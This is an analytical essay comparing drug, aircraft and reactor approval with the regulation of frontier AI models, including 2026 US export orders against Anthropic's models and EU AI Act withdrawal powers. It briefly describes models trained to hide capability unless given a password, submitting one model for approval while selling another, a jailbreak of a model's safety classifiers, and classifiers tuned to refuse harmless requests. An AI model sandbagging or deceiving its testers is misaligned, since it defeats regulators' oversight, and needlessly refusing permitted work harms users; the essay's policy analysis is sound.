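Economists have tried to measure how much harm the FDA's caution has done. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) estimated that the 1962 amendments did as much net harm as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. The law saved people money they would have wasted on useless drugs, but Peltzman found that they lost much more because companies stopped developing some good drugs. The number of new drugs fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to about 17 in the late 1960s. However, the decline seems to have begun before the law, and it is unclear how much of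 it was due to regulation.

Peltzman was studying the 1962 requirement to prove that a drug works. Companies had already had to give the FDA evidence of safety since 1938. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, used that fact to argue against the 1962 law. They argued that thalidomide was a failure of safety, so a new rule about effectiveness would have done little to prevent it, and that the rule has since caused deaths by reducing the supply of useful drugs. This is a good argument against copying all of drug law for AI. A regulator that tested only for catastrophic risk would not need to ask whether Heron worked well.

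A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews. The median review time fell from nearly three years in 1993 to about 15 months, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Quantifying High Cost Of Caution May Speed Drug Approval Process*. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a paper by the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) estimated the economic gain at $18–31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion.

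Those ranges nearly overlap. If the true gain were at the bottom of its range and the safety cost at the top, the net benefit would be only $1.4 billion, and a single widely used harmful drug could eliminate it. Critics have made roughly this objection about Vioxx, a painkiller that came off the market after researchers linked it to heart attacks. They argue that the original data understated the harm from FDA-approved drugs that companies later withdrew.

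*Peltzman Revisited* adds a more recent case for speed, the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020, which it credits with unprecedented net benefits.

These studies compare stricter and looser versions of FDA approval, and none compares it with having no approval system. The user-fee results suggest that a regulator can keep its veto and still cut delays if it has the money to hire reviewers. The benefits of the veto are harder to measure. The 17 affected births in the United States, compared with more than 10,000 worldwide, give some idea of the harm that one refusal prevented, but most bad drugs are stopped too early for anyone to know what harm they would have done.

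### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves the design, and a production certificate, which allows it to build copies. To get the type certificate, the company first agrees with the FAA on the "certification basis", a list of requirements that the aircraft must meet, and then on tests for each requirement. The company loads prototypes until parts reach their limits and flies them in harsh conditions, and the FAA checks the results before issuing the type certificate.

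For large airliners, the list has thousands of requirements. One is that a flight attendant must have an emergency way into the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. The FAA can be this specific because engineers have decades of experience with how aircraft fail. It can sometimes even quantify acceptable risk, as in its rules for commercial space launches, which cap the expected number of casualties from the main hazards at 0.0001 per launch.

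Salvador's scheme for AI follows the aircraft process closely. A developer would need authorisation before a very large training run. During training, the regulator and the developer would write the requirements and plan a test for each one. A model that passed would get a "deployment card" stating where and how the developer could offer it. Preparing the tests during training would save time. The process also suits an industry in which a few companies build expensive products in similar stages.

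Salvador's main evidence for the FAA's methods was the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and 2022. That record worsened in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, though the collision had little to do with how the FAA approves designs. The Boeing 737 MAX weakens the argument more.

The FAA delegates many of its checks to manufacturers' employees, who test and approve parts of an aircraft on the agency's behalf. Boeing staff did much of this work on the MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing had persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the MAX from a crew-alert requirement, and it covered up what it knew about unsafe systems during certification, according to Salvador.

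On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA let other MAX aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that. The United States followed on 13 March and kept the MAX grounded until the FAA cleared a redesign in November 2020. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

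The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, show how an approval system can give false reassurance when the regulator relies on the company for its facts. The Federal Aviation Administration would have found it hard to avoid delegating certification work to Boeing, which employed most of the people who understood the aircraft. AI regulators would be in the same position, because even outside evaluators depend on the developer for access to its models.

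The grounding of the 737 MAX, on the other hand, worked as a block on an approved product, although it came after the second crash when it should have come after the first. Regulators knew where every MAX was and which airlines flew it. The FAA used the same power in January 2024, when it grounded similar aircraft for inspection after a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX in flight. A government could find and stop a model on its developer's servers just as easily, but not an open-weight model.

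AI also makes some kinds of cheating easier. A developer could get one model approved and sell another, or train a model to appear less capable unless the user supplies a password. Volkswagen similarly sold cars that ran cleanly only when they detected an emissions test. Salvador suggests that the regulator repeat a secret sample of the developer's tests, and that the law reward and protect whistleblowers, since a Volkswagen employee was the first to alert regulators to the fraud.

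Carpenter and Ezell argue that a drug company has good reason not to lie to the FDA, because it makes most of its profit from new products and will soon need the agency's goodwill again. Salvador thinks the same holds for AI developers, whose models become outdated within a year or so. An aircraft manufacturer sells one design for decades, which may help explain why Boeing took the risk of misleading its regulator. But the incentive to be honest would be weakest when it mattered most, because a developer that expected its next model to give it a decisive lead might not worry much about the regulator's opinion of the one after.

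### Reactors and approval before construction

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, provided they obtained a federal licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing in 1975. Under the traditional procedure, a company needs a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it. The NRC can also certify a standard design, so that each buyer does not have to settle the same design questions again.

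The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took about six years to certify a small reactor designed by the American company NuScale. NuScale applied at the end of 2016, after spending more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the design and application. NRC staff finished their safety review in August 2020, and the certification became law in early 2023. By then NuScale had already submitted a more powerful version, which the NRC approved in May 2025.

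A reactor design is still useful after six years of review because it changes slowly and the plant will run for decades. Its dangers are also well defined. Engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, and can combine those rates to estimate how likely the core is to melt. Inspectors can compare the finished plant with the approved drawings. A frontier model is out of date long before six years have passed, and nobody has failure rates for its parts.

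Reactor licensing is still the closest precedent for approving a training run, since in both cases the regulator must decide before the product exists. Belfield proposed a "safety case" as the step between notice of a large run and a requirement for permission. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and nuclear plant operators must make one. Before training, a developer could describe its security, testing plans and the abilities it expected the model to have, but not show what the model would do. The regulator would therefore mostly be judging the company.

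Mark and Scher took a narrower lesson from the NRC, which requires reactors to have features that prevent accidents after construction. For AI, they suggested air-gapping (keeping a system off outside networks) and measures that stop anyone from copying the weights out. These would help even if the safety case were wrong. Inspectors could also check them with existing methods, which is not true of most claims about how a model will behave.

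*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, borrows two other parts of nuclear oversight. Government agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. Examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants and large banks. For a model that changes every few weeks, permanent examiners could provide better oversight than a single decision at launch. But they might also grow too close to the company, a common worry about on-site inspectors.

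### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

The White House soon backed away from Hassett's remark. The executive order that followed in June 2026 set up a voluntary process and ruled out mandatory licensing. An analysis in Just Security argued that the order still laid the groundwork for licensing, because it called for a government benchmark to measure when a model's cyber abilities become dangerous. A regulator would need such a benchmark to base a refusal on more than an official's impression.

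Castro rejected the comparison with drugs altogether in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He argued that a drug is a physical intervention in the body, while a model is an information product, closer to software or publishing, which Americans do not have to clear with the government first. Constitutional questions aside, the objection has some practical force, because a drug does much the same thing in a trial as at home, while the harm from a model depends on what a user asks and then does with the answer. The objection is weaker for cyber abilities, which testers can observe directly.

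Castro also objected to the delay. Developers release new models every few months, and Castro said the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. But much of that time goes into building and flying prototypes, and an AI regulator would have far fewer products to examine than the FDA, which oversees about 20,000 prescription drugs. A review lasting weeks seems possible, at least for tests prepared in advance.

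Salvador, who supports licensing, considered writing the list of requirements one of its hardest problems. Public access, internal deployment and open weights would each need different conditions, and tests become useless within a few years as models master them. Regulators may also assume that future accidents will resemble past ones. Even a complete list of separate dangers could miss how they combine. Regulators of medicines and aircraft once had the same problem and filled in their lists partly by investigating deaths, which is a poor way to learn how to prevent a catastrophe.

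Safety cases partly avoid this problem, because the developer has to identify the dangers and argue that its safeguards are adequate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes growing interest in the method, but also the difficulty of justifying a release when nobody can be sure of its downstream effects. The regulator would be judging an argument instead of checking a measurement, which requires more skilled staff and gives officials more discretion.

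Staffing may be the easiest of the missing conditions to fix, though it would be expensive. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. The FDA's budget for the safety of medical products was $4.6 billion in 2024, about half of it from company fees, while Sexton's figure for CAISI was $15 million. Salvador noted that only about 5 per cent of people with doctorates in AI worked for the government. A regulator with a handful of applicants would need far fewer people than the FAA, and the developers could easily pay for them. But an agency funded by fees from five companies might hesitate to offend one of them.

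Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped to create modern AI, called for FDA-style approval of AI in October 2026 (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He said that a drug company spends about a billion dollars to convince the FDA and that AI should face a requirement at least as demanding, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). Developers already use AI to improve AI, and Hinton guessed that the situation might become much worse within a year or two. If he is right, regulators do not have the decades that the FDA and FAA had to develop their expertise, and they would have to start refusing models with the crude tests they have now.

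Free-market critics worry more about who would hold the veto. Castro pointed to Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War and asked how it would have gone if the government could have held up every model the company wanted to sell. Castro also expected foreign developers to keep releasing models online, so the veto would burden American companies while determined attackers used foreign models instead.

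In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute after the June shutdown, Londoño (2026) shared the fear of political abuse and called FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but thought the government's improvised controls might be worse. The FDA has to give reasons tied to specific risks, and a company can appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate in private over an order based on verbal evidence, with no published standard for what would make its model safe enough to return.

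## The United States in 2026: export controls and voluntary review

The improvised controls that Londoño criticised followed Anthropic's own decision to restrict a model. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of software flaws, and judged it too dangerous for public release. It let a few dozen security firms, large technology companies and the US government test the model under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. HSF Kramer calls the model Mythos 5, but that is the name of a successor Anthropic released in June.

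The Trump administration had until then promised to leave AI developers alone. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. By May 2026 the Commerce Department was signing agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios called this a sharp change of direction in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

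The White House also drafted an executive order on frontier models and invited AI executives to watch the president sign it in late May. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House cancelled the ceremony after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump explained that he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order, which cut the maximum government review period from 90 days to 30.

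### Executive Order 14409

The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified set of tests for a model's cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides which models cross that threshold. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, noted in *AISN #75* that the order divided testing among the NSA and other security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role.

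The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask the government whether a model still in development was covered, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, provides for government access up to 30 days before the trusted partners get the model, though many summaries describe a 30-day review before public release. If Tarn wanted to give Heron to water utilities on 1 May, it could give officials access from 1 April. The order does not specify how long the utilities would then have Heron to themselves.

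The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. On the day of the signing, the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the framework relied on incentives and did not make release conditional on government approval.

The clause limits only that one section of the order. A later clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, including the Commerce Department's authority over exports. The order therefore created no licence requirement, but it did not stop the department from imposing one under its export authority.

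Reactions at the time differed over how voluntary the review would be in practice. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the voluntarism a fiction and feared that officials would use such open-ended orders to influence other aspects of AI, including content. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, noted that a major developer could decline to take part, or that 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding.

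### How export law reaches a model

The Commerce Department never published its June order against Anthropic, so its legal basis is partly a matter of inference. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department adviser, thought that it most likely rested on the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The argument has four steps:

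1. The regulations cover information as well as physical goods. They define controlled "technology" to include information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, such as software for carrying out cyberattacks.
2. An export does not have to cross a border. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country.
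3. An exporter needs a licence from BIS for whatever the regulations restrict.
4. BIS can impose that requirement on a single company at once with an "is informed" letter. It used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, and HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received some as recently as 2025.

The difficult part is deciding which technology a developer exports when somebody abroad types a question into a chatbot. Rozenshtein considered three answers.

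The clearest candidate for export controls is a model's weights, which a company could send abroad. A Biden administration rule put some weights on the control list, but Trump rescinded it. If a model runs on Anthropic's own servers, controlling its weights would affect hardly anyone except foreign employees.

A second possibility is that the model's answers could count as controlled technology, for example if Fable 5 gave a user in another country working instructions for a cyberattack. But most answers contain no such instructions, and Anthropic's filters were meant to block those that did. On this theory, the government could justify banning all foreign use only as a precaution, by showing that the filters were unreliable.

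The broadest theory is that any use of the model is an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. The bill weakens the government's case because it suggests that existing law doesn't cover remote use, but legislators sometimes pass a bill just to settle a doubt.

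The order, as Anthropic described it, also seems broader than the deemed-export rule. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents, but Anthropic said it was told to cut off "any foreign national", including its own employees.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, in collaboration with the US government. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

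Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break the models' safeguards, Quartz reported. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards that opens up a whole range of harmful behaviour.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and HSF Kramer says it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. To obey in time, Anthropic had to cut off Americans too. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, and an address shows a user's rough location but not their citizenship.

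Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship, presumably in response to the order. If it checked citizenship, a similar order in future might shut out only foreigners. American customers would then keep their access, but they would have to prove their nationality. Foreign businesses would still lose access, and some had already built the models into their work. Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access.

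The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was.

Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown it could get past Fable 5's safeguards. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused. He described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon usable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate. Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the White House, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*. Officials feared what foreign adversaries could do with the model's cyber abilities. The Center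 for AI Safety thought that if the safeguards were easy to bypass, the risks could be as large as those that prompt intervention in other industries.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government had known about before the release. The company reviewed Amazon's report with officials and tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless. In its view, the jailbreak had unlocked some of these requests, for routine defensive work, but none of Mythos 5's special abilities. Anthropic did not expect any model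 to be completely immune to jailbreaks.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most specific evidence that either side made public, although the company ran the tests itself. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers were closer to Anthropic's view than to Sacks's. Officials could still reasonably have worried that somebody who had found one gap would find a wider one, but the same worry applied to other companies' models with similar cyber abilities, which the government reportedly had no plans to restrict. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, which made it harder to believe that the model's risk was the only motive.

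### The terms of return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, the version built for the public, but came back first. This order makes sense if the government was relying on its knowledge of the users, because it could vet a list of organisations but not all of Fable 5's customers.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time and passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

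The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own announcement lists what it promised:

- Officials would get earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They could test the safeguards as well as the model, with help from Anthropic's staff.
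- Anthropic would tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on hostile activity before publishing them.
- It would set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic presented these partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation. They included no penalty for failure, but the Commerce Department could still send another letter.

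The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account is right, the June jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would have given officials a firmer basis for their arguments, though the companies drafting this one have an interest in where the threshold for a serious jailbreak is set.

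Anthropic negotiated instead of suing and got the models back in 18 days. HSF Kramer suggested that other companies might also get faster results by negotiating. But because Anthropic never asked a court whether remote use of a model is an export, the Commerce Department can make the same claim against the next company.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of early users

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Fortune (2026) reported that the flagship version, Sol, had made its largest gains in finding and exploiting software flaws.

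OpenAI agreed, and the limited preview began on 26 June. The company's announcement said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But according to the technology publication The Information, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (quoted in McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). If officials approve each customer, rather than only seeing a list of those OpenAI has chosen, they can deny a particular bank or hospital the early access its competitors get.

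OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. It cooperated because it thought doing so was the quickest way to a general release. The administration approved the release on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July.

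The delay lasted about two weeks, which is short compared with review times for medicines and aircraft. Giving defenders access first makes sense on safety grounds, and both companies had already adopted staged release for their strongest cyber models before officials became involved in choosing the users. The objection is that officials published no criteria for choosing the partners or ending the preview, and companies that were left out had no way to appeal.

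### The framework that nobody published

The order's 60-day deadline was 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework had been ready on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with more than ten companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish it and that only companies in the process would learn the details.

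Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which interviewed people briefed on that meeting. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review of up to 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it and limited access for employees. If that limit applies to the developer's own staff, the framework also restricts internal deployment. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers would then examine something close to the public version, but any serious problems they found would be most expensive to fix at that stage.

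Open-weight models are exempt, and the framework reportedly says that nothing in it restricts them after release. The exemption is strange on safety grounds, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so a check before release is more important for an open-weight model than for a closed one. There are other arguments for the exemption. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have said that open models strengthen competition and help people defend their systems, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. An American review would also do little about open-weight models from China.

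No single office is in charge. The national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were jointly leading the work in August, so a developer that disagreed with a tester could not be sure who would settle the dispute.

Keeping the cyber tests secret is defensible, since publishing them would help developers train their models to pass and might show attackers what to look for. But the executive order classifies only the tests and does not require the government to hide who has to take part, how long a review lasts or how officials choose trusted partners. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry worries that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for the standards it used to assess models, and questioned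 the basis of the order against Anthropic.

In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right also called for publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favoured the large companies that had read the rules. A newcomer cannot prepare for a review whose terms it has never seen, even if it can afford the compliance costs usually blamed for protecting incumbents.

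The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what was still unclear, including which models the framework covered and who had access to the text.

### Whether this is licensing in fact

Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article that called the arrangement a "de facto licensing system". Conner argued that the steps together amount to a licence, although no single step created one. The government sets the standard, helps decide who gets a model early and tells the company when it may release the model to everyone. In Conner's view, other companies cooperate because they fear being treated as Anthropic was. Conner accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, and that a different administration might have done something similar,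 but objected that one president could do this in secret and without authority from Congress.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described to Yicai a system of "soft compliance" in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's wording supports the critics. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

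However, no published rule makes it illegal to release a frontier model without a review. WilmerHale's reading of the executive order still matches the text, although the firm wrote it ten days before the order against Anthropic.

The two episodes also differ. OpenAI waited for officials to agree before selling its finished model widely, which is how licensing works. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale without needing approval, and the government then forced it off the market. That is closer to withdrawal, although Fable 5 needed official permission to return.

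The system is also worse for developers than licensing in one respect, because completing the voluntary review does not assure them that they can keep a model on sale. A drug company with FDA approval can sell its product until the agency withdraws approval under a legal procedure. Anthropic let officials test two models before release, but three days after the launch it could no longer offer either of them.

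The autumn releases provided little public evidence of whether the framework worked as a licence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after delaying it for several weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026), a post by OpenAI, attributed the delay to the company's own safety rules. Astra was the first model to reach the level of cyber ability that those rules call "critical", meaning that it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into attacks without a person guiding each step. The post describes new safeguards and tests at length but mentions no government review.

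OpenAI released Astra first to organisations in the Daybreak Access programme and planned to give paying customers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. Later in September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Anthropic again released one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1 for vetted individuals and organisations.

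The companies appear to have made these decisions themselves, and OpenAI's rules gave it enough reason to wait. Officials may also have reviewed the models privately, since the framework includes confidentiality terms. A company that expects an export order might be more cautious without being asked, and an outsider could not distinguish that from ordinary prudence.

Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report cited in eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. No public evidence connects that decision to the American framework, but Conner leaves open whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British testers could lose access to American models under a rule they cannot read.

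## The European Union's power to restrict or withdraw a model

The European Union's rules are public, unlike the White House's secret review framework. The EU AI Act of 2024 states which models it covers, what their developers must do and how the European Commission can act against them. It does not require approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale, so Tarn could offer Heron to customers in Paris without waiting for an official to read the test results. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand information about a model, test it, and tell the developer to take it off the EU market.

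Developers' duties under the Act began a year before these powers, on 2 August 2025. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that developers of models already on the market by that date generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### From notification to withdrawal

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls into this category, and the Commission can add others because of their abilities or number of users. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, points out that companies plan their computation well ahead, so they can give notice before training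 ends. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and it does not have to delay a release while it waits for the Commission's answer.

The developer must then assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Developers of open-weight models in this category have the same duties. In its answers, the Commission adds that they may need to deal with the risks before release, because safeguards are harder to apply afterwards. The American framework exempts these open-weight models.

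The European Commission recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office. Article 90 lets the panel send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert needs a simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not oblige it to, and the Commission can also start a case without one.

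Article 91 covers the power to request documents and information. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

If the answers are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. In July 2026 the Commission set out the access this involves in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model, with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Without those logs, Tarn would find it harder to learn the tests and train Heron's successor to pass them. Unlike CAISI's tests, an evaluation under Article 92 is compulsory, and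 a company that refuses one risks a fine.

Before any of these steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Suppose the evaluators find that a novice can bypass Heron's filter. Tarn might offer to restrict Heron to vetted water utilities until it has built a better filter. The Commission could make that promise legally binding and close the matter, then reopen it if Tarn broke the promise. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Settling this way gives the Commission a quick result and lets the company avoid a formal finding that it broke the law.

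If the dialogue fails, Article 93 lists three measures that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

- The developer must comply with its basic duties, such as documenting the model.
- It must reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one.
- It must restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Only the second measure explicitly depends on an evaluation. On a literal reading, the Commission would need less evidence to remove Heron from the market than to demand a better filter. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

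The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the closest the EU comes to refusing a release. The Commission must first find an apparent breach of the Act, so it could not block a dangerous model whose developer seemed to have followed every rule. The power's legal basis is also uncertain. The Act's articles on requesting measures and on fines do not mention interim orders, and a developer could argue that the Commission cannot give itself such a power in a regulation about procedure.

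### What gives a "request" its force

Article 93 uses the word "request", but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's other rules on these models, withholding information and refusing access for an evaluation. (Christoph gives a lower limit of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for the last two, but the text of Article 101 contains no lower tier.)

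If Tarn has a turnover of €20 billion, its maximum fine is €600 million, which is 3 per cent of turnover. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3 per cent is €3 million, so the higher limit of €15 million applies, and the fine could be as much as 15 per cent of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a fine of more than €9 billion.

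Before fining Tarn, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. Tarn's outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the Commission's file. On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 has no rule on whether Tarn could also challenge the original request in court before any fine. That would probably depend on whether the judges regarded the request as a binding decision.

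A withdrawal could cost Tarn far more than the fine. Suppose it earns a quarter of its revenue, €5 billion a year, from selling Heron in the EU. The maximum fine equals about 44 days of those sales. If Tarn expected only one fine, it might make more money by keeping Heron on the market and paying. But the Commission could presumably fine it again for continuing to refuse, and many banks and hospitals would hesitate to rely on a model that the Commission had told its developer to withdraw. The law should be clearer about whether the Commission can also impose "periodic penalty payments", which build up for as long as a company disobeys. Article 101 mentions them when it explains how to set the amount, but its list of powers includes only fines. The FRONTIER Act would explicitly allow daily penalties.

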